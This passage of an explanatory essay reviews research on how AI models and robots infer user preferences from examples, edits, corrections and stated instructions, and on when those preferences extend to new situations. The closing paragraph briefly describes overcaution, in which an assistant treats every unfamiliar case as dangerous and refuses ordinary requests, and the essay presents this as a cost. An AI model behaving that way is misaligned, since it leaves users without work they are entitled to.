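Shafto and colleagues tested their equations with a game in which a teacher thinks of a rectangle on a board and marks points inside or outside it. The best two inside points are at opposite corners, because a learner who expects this can draw the tightest rectangle around them. Eighteen students played the teacher. After adjustment for area, 87% of their inside points were in the corners and 97% of their outside points were close to the edge. Students who heard that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the inside points near the corners, but students who had instead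 picked which points to ask about did not.

Ho and colleagues studied how people act when they are showing someone a task rather than just doing it. About 60 participants moved across a grid of colored tiles towards a goal, knowing which colors were safe and which lost them points. Half played only for their own points. The other half also earned the points a second person would win on a different grid after watching them. Participants who were showing the task visited a wider variety of safe colors. They also went back over tiles they had already crossed an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the others. Going back doesn't help someone reach the goal, but it shows an observer that the tile is safe.

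People who teach text patterns also don't pick their examples at random. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), participants taught regular expressions (formulas that specify which strings of text match) by giving strings that did or did not match. They gave their examples in clusters, and the order mattered. The size principle ignores order and treats each example as an independent draw, so a learner using it would miss part of what such a teacher conveys.

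Children draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues built a toy that could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed mirror image. An experimenter told some preschoolers "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and demonstrated only the squeak. When these children played with the toy, they found an average of 0.72 of the other three functions. Children who saw the experimenter discover the squeak by accident found 1.2, and those who saw no demonstration found 1.15. When the experimenter gave the same lesson but stopped right after the squeak, saying she "forgot to write down something", the children found 1.3. The children who were taught seem to have assumed that the lesson covered everything the toy did unless it was interrupted.

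In a second experiment, children who overheard the lesson being given to another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, close to the 0.50 for those who were taught directly. Those who overheard it being given to an adult found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues expected this, because a teacher chooses examples to suit what the pupil already knows, and a child can assume that another child knows about as much as she does. They concede that the children may just have paid less attention to the lesson for the adult. An assistant that reads a user's advice to a new employee must likewise consider what the employee already knows. If the user sends him three messages to teammates as models, she may have left out messages to clients because he already knows how to write to them.

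The evidence is weaker when nobody is obviously teaching. In one of three tasks in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee gave 22 students a few temperatures at which a bacterium survives and asked how likely it was to survive at others. If the students assumed the examples were drawn from the bacterium's true range, more examples within the same limits should have made them more doubtful about temperatures outside those limits. Their estimates did fall across the three tasks, but by only 2.3 percentage points on average.

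Navarro and colleagues explain this with a model in which people treat only a share *θ* of the examples as draws from the scope and the rest as having merely come up. With |*X*| for the number of possible cases, an example inside the scope has the probability

$$P(x \mid h) = (1-\theta)\frac{1}{|X|} + \theta\,\frac{1}{|h|}$$

Most people's answers fitted a fairly small *θ*, though some were at zero and a few near 1. In the email case, a *θ* of 0.2 gives a 0.058 chance that the habit covers a colleague outside the team, assuming the messages that merely came up were equally likely to go to any of the 200 contacts. If nine in ten of those messages go to teammates anyway, the chance is 0.52. So even an assistant that knew the right *θ* would also have to know whom the user normally writes to.

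In a second experiment, Navarro and colleagues told 20 people where the examples came from. Some read that a local guide had given them delicious fruit, and others that they had gathered fruit more or less at random. The estimates of *θ* did not differ between the two groups. Twenty people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and Navarro and colleagues suspect that their stories were too subtle, since Xu and Tenenbaum had found an effect in another study when they changed the sampling procedure more openly. Still, an assistant shouldn't count on users to notice what their choice of examples implies.

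### Whether language models take the source into account

Two studies from 2026 are relevant, though neither gives a model the same examples under all three sampling assumptions. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as teachers. Each model watched an imaginary learner take a route through a network of points with rewards, then revealed one connection to help the learner plan a better route. For most models, the choices best matched those of an ideal teacher who works out which connections the learner doesn't know about. Prompting the models to reason about the learner first did not reliably improve their teaching.

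An assistant needs the opposite skill of recognizing when somebody is teaching it. *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Models played a translation student who either received a deliberate correction from a teacher or accidentally saw the teacher's own translation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed their confidence less after the deliberate correction. They evidently noticed the difference, but gave less weight to information chosen for them. That can be sensible in this setup, because in some conditions the teacher and student were competing and the teacher had a reason to mislead. A user has no such reason when she forwards examples to her own assistant. The study also used single translations instead of sets of examples, and both models are now old, so it is weak evidence of how a current assistant would interpret three forwarded emails.

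### If the user was not teaching

An assistant that assumes the user is teaching it can learn more from each example, but it can also see lessons in behavior that wasn't meant to teach anything. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that knows the pavement is always allowed and has to work out whether it may also walk on the grass. If both are allowed, a person who is just going somewhere takes the grass half the time, while a person who wants to teach the robot that grass is allowed always takes it.

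The robot then sees someone take the pavement. If it began with even odds that grass is allowed and assumes she was just walking, it now puts the chance at one in three. If it assumes she was teaching, it concludes that grass is forbidden, which is far too strong if she was just walking. The same mistake can happen with email. A user who spent her morning emailing her team has told the assistant nothing about clients, but an assistant that treats her emails as a lesson becomes certain that clients should get a greeting.

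The opposite mistake is also possible, since an assistant can treat a real lesson as ordinary behavior and learn too little from it. Milli and Dragan prove a general result about the two mismatches. Let *H*₀ be a user who simply acts and *H*₁ one who teaches, let *R*₀ be an agent that assumes she simply acts and *R*₁ one that assumes she teaches, and let *U* be how well the pair does at a goal they share. Then

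$$U(R_1, H_1) \ge U(R_0, H_1) \ge U(R_0, H_0) \ge U(R_1, H_0)$$

The proof has three steps, one for each inequality. First, *R*₁ is by definition the best possible agent for a user who teaches, so *R*₀ cannot do better with her. Second, the teaching user adapts her behavior to help *R*₀, so the pair does at least as well as *R*₀ does with a user who simply acts. Third, *R*₀ is the best possible agent for a user who simply acts, so *R*₁ cannot do better with that user. The worst of the four pairings is therefore a user who simply acts with *R*₁, which assumes she is teaching.

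Milli and Dragan conclude that it may be safer not to assume a teacher. That follows if the aim is to avoid the worst outcome, but the theorem only ranks the outcomes and doesn't show how far apart they are. Suppose that with a user who is teaching, the agent scores 95 if it assumes a teacher and 70 if it doesn't, while with a user who isn't teaching, it scores 55 and 60 respectively. Wrongly assuming a teacher then loses 5 points, while failing to recognize one loses 25. If half of all users teach, an agent that always assumes a teacher averages 75, and one that never does averages 65. Which assumption is better therefore depends on how much each mistake loses in the task and on how many users are teaching.

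Their evidence from real behavior supports the cautious assumption more strongly than the theorem does. They took the paths that Ho's participants had walked across the colored tiles and had both kinds of agent infer which colors were safe. As the theorem predicts, the agent that assumed a teacher did significantly worse with people who were only playing than the other agent did with people who were teaching. But contrary to the theorem, it also did slightly worse than the other agent when both learned from people who were teaching. This difference was not statistically significant, but assuming a teacher brought no visible benefit even when people were teaching.

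One reason is that people who mean to teach don't all do it the way the model predicts. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the participants whose task was to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the accuracy of the agent that assumed a teacher fell by about ten points to 90%, while the other agent's accuracy hardly changed. That explains only part of the result, because the agent that assumed a teacher would still have been ahead at 90%. The participants must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

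A blend of the two models predicted people's paths much more accurately, but an agent that used it was no better at inferring the safe colors. A model can improve its predictions by getting the frequency of unambiguous actions right, which doesn't help the inference, and still misjudge the ambiguous ones. In the email case, an assistant could predict very well how often the user writes to her team and still draw the wrong conclusions about clients from those messages.

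An assistant can learn more from examples chosen to teach, even if it doesn't assume they were chosen for that purpose. Ho and colleagues found that a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which treated every path as an ordinary attempt to reach the goal, learned which colors were safe better from people who were demonstrating the task than from people who were just playing. Similarly, if the user forwards a message to a client without a greeting, the assistant learns that she leaves out greetings with clients too, whatever it believes about her reasons.

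Narrow preferences are harder to teach to an assistant that assumes the user's examples merely came up. Suppose a user forwards three messages she sent to teammates without a greeting, and she means only her team. The assistant still gives a 0.667 chance that she skips greetings with the rest of the company too. To correct it, she would have to add a message with a greeting to a colleague outside her team. Milli and Dragan suggest putting effort into agents that are easier to teach, and this assistant could tell her that her three examples don't show how she writes to everyone else.

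## What does a correction add?

If the user's three messages merely came up in the course of her work, the assistant could see a hundred more like them and learn nothing about how she writes to clients, but it can learn something from a single correction. Suppose it drafts the email to the client without a greeting, and the user adds "Dear Ms Okafor" before sending it. The assistant can now compare what it did with what she wanted. It also has its first negative example, a message to which her habit of skipping greetings does not apply.

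Like a message that began "Dear Mr Lindqvist", the correction rules out the widest scope. If all three scopes started with a probability of one third, the team and the company now have a posterior probability of 0.5 each. The assistant doesn't need to consider how she chooses examples, because the task determined the recipient and the assistant wrote the draft. It only has to estimate how likely she would be to change that draft under each scope.

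She may also have had an unrelated reason. Perhaps this client complained last week, and the user wanted to be especially polite. Suppose she would restore the greeting one time in ten for a reason like that, even if she normally greets nobody. The likelihoods are then 1, 1 and 0.1, and the posteriors are 0.476 for the team, 0.476 for the company and 0.048 for all contacts. If she restored the greeting for a second client too, the posterior for all contacts would fall to 0.005. A second restored greeting for Ms Okafor would be weaker evidence, because the same complaint could explain both.

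The correction doesn't help the assistant choose between the team and the company as the preference's scope. But if the assistant later greets a colleague outside the team and the user deletes the greeting, only the company fits, assuming none of her edits was a slip. Two corrections, one on each side of the boundary, are enough to find it. An assistant that can rely on being corrected may sometimes be able to skip a question, provided the user sees its work before it takes effect.

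### Which part of the correction counts

Most edits change several things at once. Suppose the user restores the greeting, cuts a paragraph by half, and changes the delivery date from Tuesday to Thursday. The date is a fact about this delivery, not a preference. She may like short paragraphs, or this one may have rambled. She may have restored the greeting because Ms Okafor is a client, because the email brings bad news, or because the two have never met. Working out which of several possible causes produced an outcome is called credit assignment.

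Roboticists face this problem when people push a robot's arm to correct it. Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a solution in 2018, and Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe it in more detail. In their main example, a robot carries a cup of coffee to a table. It scores possible paths by a few features, such as the path's length, the cup's height above the table and the cup's tilt. If it carries the cup too high, the person pushes the arm down. The robot estimates the path the person wants and compares it with its own:

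$$\hat{\theta}^{\,t+1} = \hat{\theta}^{\,t} + \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_h^t) - \Phi(\xi_r^t)\big)$$

Here *θ̂* is the robot's estimate of how much each feature matters, and Φ adds up the features along a path. The person's path is *ξ_h*, the robot's is *ξ_r*, and *α* sets the size of each update. The robot gives more weight to any feature that is higher on the person's path than on its own. Because it changes the weights and not just the current path, the robot also extrapolates. If someone has pushed it closer to one table, it will also move closer to a second table.

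Someone who pushes the arm down may also tilt the cup by accident, and the formula treats the tilt as intended. The 2018 proposal assumes that people mean to change one feature at a time, so the robot updates only the feature that changed most. Losey and colleagues simulated a clumsy user who tended to pull the cup towards their own body. This user corrected the robot at an average of 5.24 moments when it updated every feature, and at 3.56 when it updated only one. With a simulated user who made no mistakes, the two methods did equally well.

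Twelve people tried both versions on a real robot arm, with mixed results. When the cup's height and tilt were both wrong, the robot that updated one feature at a time learned the weights better. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the tilt alone but worse at learning the height. Participants felt they had less to undo with that version, but they didn't spend significantly less time or force on their corrections. The robot also had only three features to consider, far fewer than an email has.

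In email, it would be more useful to look for changes that recur than for large ones, which often matter less. The shortened paragraph changes many more words than the greeting, but a user who restores the greeting in four emails to clients is probably expressing a preference. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) takes a related approach with robots, which learn from a series of connected corrections instead of treating each one separately.

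Sometimes no feature the agent knows about explains the correction. Suppose the user restores "Hi Tom" in a note to her teammate because it is his first day back after a long illness. Under all three scopes, Tom gets no greeting. If the chance of an exception is one in ten under each, the likelihoods are equal and the posterior doesn't change. Bayes' rule only compares the scopes with each other, so it can't show that all three leave out a relevant feature.

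Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate how well it understands the person. In simplified form, they assume that a person takes action *u* with probability

$$P(u \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta C_\theta(u)}$$

where *C_θ*(*u*) is the cost of the action if the person's preferences are *θ*. At *β* = 0 the person acts at random, and as *β* grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. Most methods fix *β* in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it along with *θ*. If some *θ* explains a push well, *β* comes out high and the robot learns from the push as usual. If none does, *β* comes out low. The push then looks almost equally likely whatever the person wants, so the robot learns little from it. With a fixed *β*, a robot that had no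 feature for distance to the table could mistake a push towards the table for evidence about some other feature.

The method can't identify the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues also note that the robot may fit a correction fairly well with the wrong features and misclassify the remaining mismatch as noise. This happens more often when its model allows a wider range of preferences. This is likely to be a serious problem for language models, which can generate a plausible reason for almost any single edit. The error may show only after many edits, when no single explanation fits them all.

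### When the user changes nothing

Suppose the assistant leaves out the greeting and the user sends the email to the client unchanged. If she always corrected mistakes, this would prove that she greets nobody. But if she would restore a missing greeting only half the time, the probability of no edit is 0.5 under each of the two narrower scopes and 1 under the widest, so the widest scope's posterior rises from 0.333 to 0.5. It would rise to 0.833 if she restored nine in ten missing greetings, but only to 0.385 if she restored one in five.

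More unedited drafts may not add any evidence. Suppose she either checks every draft carefully or reads none of them, with equal probability. The first unedited draft to a client raises the probability of the widest scope to 0.5, and a hundred more leave it there, because a user who reads nothing would have sent them all. If she then fixes a typo in one of the drafts, the assistant learns that she reads them, and the fact that she didn't add a greeting becomes strong evidence that she didn't want one.

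Correcting a draft also takes effort. Losey and colleagues subtract a penalty for the person's effort from the reward, and their simulated users step in only when the robot strays too far from the path they want. Similarly, a user may leave a draft unedited because it is good enough to send, even if she would have written it differently. She would probably fix a wrong delivery date, but she might not bother to add a missing greeting.

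### Learning from edited drafts

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, studied assistants that learn from users' edits to the assistants' drafts. They called the general setup PRELUDE and their method CIPHER. Before writing, CIPHER looks up the most similar past tasks and combines the preferences it inferred from them. After the user edits the draft, a language model describes the preference that best explains the edits, and CIPHER stores that description with the task.

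GPT-4 played the user for 200 rounds of summarizing documents and 200 rounds of writing emails. Its preferences depended on the kind of document, which the assistant had to work out. For example, emails to friends had to be informal with no closing, while reports to superiors needed a professional greeting and closing. The table shows how many tokens (words or parts of words) the user had to change in total. For CIPHER, it shows the best version's result on each task.

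| What the assistant used | Summaries: tokens changed | Emails: tokens changed |
|---|---|---|
| nothing it had learned | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| one preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| preferences from similar past tasks (CIPHER) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| the user's true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced the editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Applying a single preference to every summary was worse than learning nothing, since an assistant that had learned to write playfully for children would also write playfully when the user wanted notes on an encyclopedia article. Looking up similar tasks reduces this over-extrapolation by limiting each preference to situations like the one it came from.

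Fewer edits don't show that the assistant has understood the user, however. Gao and colleagues checked whether each inferred preference was closer to the user's true preference for that kind of document than to their preferences for other kinds. For the version of CIPHER that needed the fewest email edits, this was true only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The preferences for different kinds of email overlap, so an inferred preference can save some editing even if it fits another kind of email better.

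If the user changes little or nothing in a draft, CIPHER stores the preference it used as the right one for that task. This worked in the experiment because the simulated user, GPT-4, checked every draft against its preferences. Gao and colleagues had to add that check as a separate step because GPT-4 otherwise edited even drafts that already met them. Real users are more likely to make the opposite mistake and let a faulty draft pass. If a busy user sends a client a draft with no greeting, unchanged, CIPHER would record that she wants none there and would look up that record when drafting an email to the next client.

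Later work has tried to make the inferred preferences more specific. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues write in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) that existing methods often produce generic descriptions that miss what is distinctive about a user. CIPHER's early notes had this fault. After 12 rounds, it had inferred that the user liked movie reviews summarized in a "straightforward, clear, and concise" style, but not that she wanted the summaries written as questions and answers.

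### When feedback spreads too far

A user can also correct an assistant in words, as in the instruction about emojis in emails to a boss. Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback like this on Mistral-7B, a small language model. They measured how much better the model followed each piece of feedback where it applied, on a scale from −1 to 1, and how much its answers changed, in either direction, where the feedback did not apply. An ideal method would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

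| Method | Improvement where the feedback applies | Change where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| put the feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| the same, but first reason about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| train the model to imitate revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| the same, plus original answers to other requests | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| train the model to prefer revised answers to its original ones | 0.326 | 0.517 |
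| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Training the model to prefer revised answers made it apply the feedback to many requests where it didn't belong, because the training examples included only requests where it did. Putting the feedback in the prompt caused nearly as much unwanted change. When the model first reasoned about whether the feedback applied, it made about half as many unwanted changes, but it also followed the feedback much less where it should have.

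Stephan and colleagues' method, C3PO, adds the missing negative examples. GPT-4 lists the kinds of request to which the feedback might apply, then writes requests that the feedback covers and others that only resemble them. The method also takes unrelated requests from an existing collection. For requests that the feedback covers, the model learns to prefer an answer revised to follow the feedback over its original answer. For all the others, it learns to reproduce its original answers. Compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, C3PO cut unwanted change by 70%, from 0.503 to 0.150, but also reduced improvement where the feedback applied, from 0.677 to 0.563.

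C3PO controls how far feedback spreads after GPT-4 has inferred from the wording where it should apply. If the user only strikes out "Hi Tom", GPT-4 has to guess where the correction applies, and C3PO then trains the model to follow that guess.

CIPHER and C3PO both date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. Many assistants now save such requests as notes and reread them later. This avoids retraining the model, but the assistant still has to judge where each request applies.

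### Reasons and choices

A user who explains her correction can remove much of the doubt about what prompted it. If she writes "I always greet people I haven't met", the assistant learns that it matters whether she has met the recipient, which it may not have considered. But people sometimes overstate their preferences. Someone irritated by one stiff email may say "never use greetings" and then restore the greeting in the next email to a client.

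Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared written descriptions of users' preferences with records of the items they had interacted with. When there were few records, predictions from the text were substantially better than predictions from the behaviour of similar users. The text predictions remained competitive as the records grew, but combining both kinds of evidence consistently gave the best results. An assistant that has seen three emails also has few records to work from, which is the situation where text helped most. However, the study was about predicting which items people would like, which is a different problem from judging how widely a habit applies.

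An agent can also learn a user's reasons by asking. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced GATE, a method in which a language model asks the user open-ended questions. In tasks about recommending content and checking email addresses, the answers were more useful than examples or instructions that users had written themselves. In a moral reasoning task, GATE did about as well as the other methods.

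In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) use CLIPR to turn such a conversation into a short list of rules. If the user says she is on a diet but likes sweet things, CLIPR might write a rule to prefer healthy snacks. They compared it with GATE, which works from the conversation itself, and with a version of CIPHER that learns from the user's corrections to its choices. In each test, several options fitted the request, and the assistant had to pick the one the user would prefer. The first three tests used simulated users, and the last two came from a study with 30 people.

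| Test | CLIPR: rules from conversation | GATE: conversation itself | CIPHER: corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen requests | 83.3% | 64.0% | 72.8% |
| tidying a house | 47.8% | 33.8% | 44.4% |
| fetching objects | 67.1% | 60.3% | 57.7% |
| people, familiar situations | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| people, new situations | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

These results don't show that reasons are better evidence than choices. CIPHER, which had only corrections, beat GATE, which had only conversation, in two of the three simulated tests. CLIPR had both, because the user also told it whether each decision was right and, if not, which option she preferred. In the new situations, which matter most for extrapolation, Hyk and Saisubramanian report a significant advantage for CLIPR over CIPHER but not over GATE. The simulated users also had fixed preferences and always answered questions in line with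 them, which real users may not do.

CLIPR's most useful idea may be how it checks what the user says against what she has chosen. When its accuracy drops unexpectedly, it can ask her another question and propose a new rule, but it adopts the rule only if doing so doesn't lower its accuracy on recent decisions she has already judged. Hyk and Saisubramanian tested this with a simulated user who gave deliberately misleading answers, and CLIPR accepted only 8 of the 33 rule changes it proposed. In the email case, the check could stop the assistant from adopting "never use greetings" after the user had restored one for Ms Okafor. But if she had only judged emails to teammates, "never use greetings" and "no greetings within the team" would both pass, because they give the same answer in every past case.

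## What if a new situation resembles none of the examples?

Suppose months of messages and corrections have made the assistant almost certain that the user leaves out greetings with all 200 of her contacts. A customer then sues over a late delivery, and she asks the assistant to write to a court for the first time. Unlike any of those contacts, the court is a public authority with its own rules for correspondence, and a letter that starts abruptly could irritate the person deciding her case.

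Until now the assistant was unsure which of the known scopes was right. More evidence could settle that, because the scopes predict different behaviour towards people she writes to. But more emails to those people won't show whether she would greet the court. The widest scope has two possible versions, one in which she greets nobody and one in which she greets only official bodies. Both predict the same behaviour towards all 200 contacts, so no correction to an email to a contact favours either version. If the assistant starts with even odds between them, it will still have even odds after a thousand such corrections.

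An assistant that never considers the exception for official bodies will miss the problem. It may assign "everyone" a posterior probability of 0.99 even though none of its evidence involves a court.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is ill-posed because many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and the court is an example of this ambiguity. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) shows that the ambiguity remains even when a person always acts in the best possible way for her goals. A reward function that gives zero to everything fits whatever she does, because any behaviour is equally good to someone who cares about nothing. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes the all-zero function, but it only selects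 a candidate and adds no information about courts.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves every choice unchanged. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, in a standard model of slightly random choice, other ambiguity goes away if the agent can observe the same person in sufficiently different environments. The assistant would learn a lot from seeing the user write to a tax office or an embassy, but it has no examples like that.

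An observer can also add an assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes one from van der Laan and colleagues. If the observer knows a way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation, the person's behaviour determines the whole reward function. But the observer has to know this beforehand, because they can't infer it from the person's behaviour alone.

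### Telling goals from mistakes

Real users also make mistakes. Suppose the user writes to the court herself and leaves out the greeting. She may prefer no greeting in letters to the court, or she may have written in a hurry and forgotten whom the letter was for.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things: a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her skills, habits and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy *π*:

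$$p(R) = \pi$$

They then suppose the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Even that isn't enough to identify the person's reward function, because for any reward function there is some planner that would produce the same behaviour. The table gives four explanations for why a user leaves out greetings.

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| quick, informal email | sensibly, with occasional slips |
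| greetings everywhere | she always does the opposite of what would serve her |
| nothing at all | she types out of habit, whatever her goals |
| each thing she does, purely for its own sake | she does whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

Only the top row is believable. The usual way to exclude contrived explanations is Occam's razor, the rule that simpler ones are more likely to be true. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. For the user who always does the opposite, define a planner −*p* that acts on the reverse of whatever reward function it receives. Then

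$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

The program for this explanation is the same as the program for the believable explanation, except for two added minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. But an agent that accepted this explanation would try to give the user the opposite of what she wants.

The bottom two rows may be simpler still, since they need little more than a record of her behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to specify which of her actions were mistakes and how large those mistakes were. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of what those people wanted would have to explain why. Armstrong later argued in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* that a person's preferences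 and biases together contain more information than her behaviour does, so the rest has to come from somewhere else.

The reversal is proved for any reasonable programming language, but the claim that the true explanation is more complex than the contrived ones is a conjecture. A person's real goals might be part of the shortest program that generates her behaviour. A strict preference for the shortest program might also reject the reversed user, because two minus signs add slightly to the program's length. But that difference is small and depends on the programming language, so it is a weak basis for such an important choice.

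People do infer each other's goals all the time. If someone groans after sending an email without its attachment, everyone in the room knows she meant to attach it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and say it shows that people share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are likely. Even a weak one, such as that people get what they want more often than not, would rule out the user who always does the opposite of what they want. A language model is trained on a great deal of human commentary about what people want and where they go wrong, so an assistant built on one probably starts with many of these assumptions. They are least reliable in unusual situations, where people disagree about what someone wanted.

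An agent can also learn how people err from tasks where their goal is obvious. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites work by Milliken and Hollinger, who used the fact that hitting obstacles is undesirable to estimate drivers' skill. Similarly, nobody wants to give the wrong delivery date in an email, so the assistant could use the user's wrong dates to estimate how often she makes mistakes in general. Once an agent knows the pattern of someone's errors, those errors can even help it infer her preferences. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a perfectly rational traveller always detours around a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, so her route shows nothing about the smaller one. A short-sighted traveller takes the smaller reward whenever it is worth anything to her, which reveals that she values it.

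But an agent that has the wrong pattern can reach badly mistaken conclusions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a driver with limited attention on a simulated road with cones and parked cars. A method that assumed the driver noticed everything could not adequately explain the driving by adjusting the rewards. Similarly, an assistant that assumes the user always notices the recipient will mistake her lapses for preferences.

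### Reading an instruction in context

A stated goal can also fail in a new situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't mention lava. A robot that takes the reward function literally may drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

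Their solution is to treat the written reward function as evidence about what she wants, gathered in the situations she had in mind. Let *w̃* be the weights she wrote down for the different kinds of terrain, *w** the weights that express what she really wants, and *M̃* the environment she was thinking of. Let *φ̃* be the average amount of each terrain the robot would cross in *M̃* if it followed *w̃*. The method assumes that she tends to write weights that work well where she expects the robot to go:

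$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, {w^*}^{\top} \tilde\phi\big)$$

A larger *β* means that she is better at choosing weights. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for what she really wants:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, {w^*}^{\top} \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*)$$

*Z̃* adds up how well all the weights she could have written would have worked, so a candidate gets no credit for goals that all of them would have satisfied.

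There is no lava in *M̃*, so the lava entry in *φ̃* is zero whatever she wrote. Two candidates that differ only in how bad lava is therefore fit her instruction equally well, and the posterior for lava stays as wide as the prior. The posterior narrows for grass and dirt, so the robot learns that it can rely on her instruction more for those terrains than for lava.

It still has to plan a route. Maximizing the average reward would throw the uncertainty away, because it gives the same route as treating the average weights as certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights from the posterior and choose the path *ξ* that does best under the least favourable of them:

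$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^{\top} \phi(\xi)$$

In an example from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the planning rule determines whether an agent cuts across one tile of unknown value or goes around it. Cutting across is worth 8.0 on average and going around 5.2, so an agent that maximizes the average cuts across. If the agent subtracts two standard deviations to allow for its uncertainty, cutting across is worth only 2.7, and the agent goes around.

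The same reasoning applies to email. Suppose a user wrote "No greetings, keep it short" in her settings with colleagues and clients in mind. Several preferences could have led her to write that. Some would make an exception for emails to a court and some wouldn't, but nearly all would cover clients, so the assistant should follow the instruction with clients and be careful when writing to a court.

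Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot that treated the reward as evidence entered lava much less often than the one that took it literally. In another test, two sensors always gave matching terrain readings during training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot headed for places that both sensors identified as the target.

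In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers for each square. It still avoided lava when the designer's reward was fitted directly to those numbers. When a classifier first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did worse, because the classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labeled it "target".

### Noticing that a situation is new

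An assistant that sorts every recipient into teammate, colleague or client has the same weakness as that classifier. It will probably classify the court as a client and see nothing unusual about the letter, so being cautious in new situations won't help if it can't tell that this is one.

Learned preferences often depend on cues that happened to go together in the examples. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes a simulated driving agent that learned from people's preferences to stay on the road. It had probably learned to recognize road by grey and grass by green, and when both colors changed at once, it could no longer judge its plans reliably. The assistant could have a similar problem with the user's contacts. If they are all people she knows and all in business, it can't tell from her emails which of the two matters.

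People's reasons can help the agent work out which feature of the examples matters. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a method that learns from comparisons of robot movements and the reasons for them. After the background colors were swapped, one version still predicted the preferred movement 79% of the time in one task and 90% in another. *GIFT* (2026) similarly ties the learned reward to the person's broader intent, since a reward function fitted only to familiar objects can assign arbitrary values to new ones. If the assistant knows that the user skips greetings because her contacts are all old acquaintances, it has a good reason to include one when it writes to the court.

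The examples may show which features the agent has not learned about. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* checks how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If people always keep a cup upright but carry it past a laptop at varying distances, they evidently took care with the cup's angle, but the robot still has to ask about the laptop. The follow-up method in *Asking Smarter Questions* keeps what the robot learned about the cup and discards its estimate for the laptop, so that the robot doesn't treat misleading demonstrations as knowledge. If the robot wrongly discards its estimate for a feature that people taught well, it has to learn that feature again.

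Variation is a poor guide for the letter to the court, however, because the examples include no emails to official bodies. To notice this, the agent has to compare the new case with those it has seen. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) measures the distance between the current situation and past ones, and asks a mentor for help when none is close enough. The measure has to capture the differences that matter. If the agent compares only length and topic, a letter to a court about a delivery will seem close to a hundred emails to clients.

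Current assistants seem to have trouble recognizing when a preference doesn't apply, even when they are given the relevant difference. *PairPref* (2026) tested eight language models on pairs of situations that had the same request and preference, but the preference suited only one situation. When the models wrote their own replies, they applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs.

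### The cost of caution

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids lava, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it also avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold. Almost every task is new in some respect, so an assistant that treated anything new as dangerous would refuse to answer a journalist or a foreign customer, and the user would soon go back to writing her own email.

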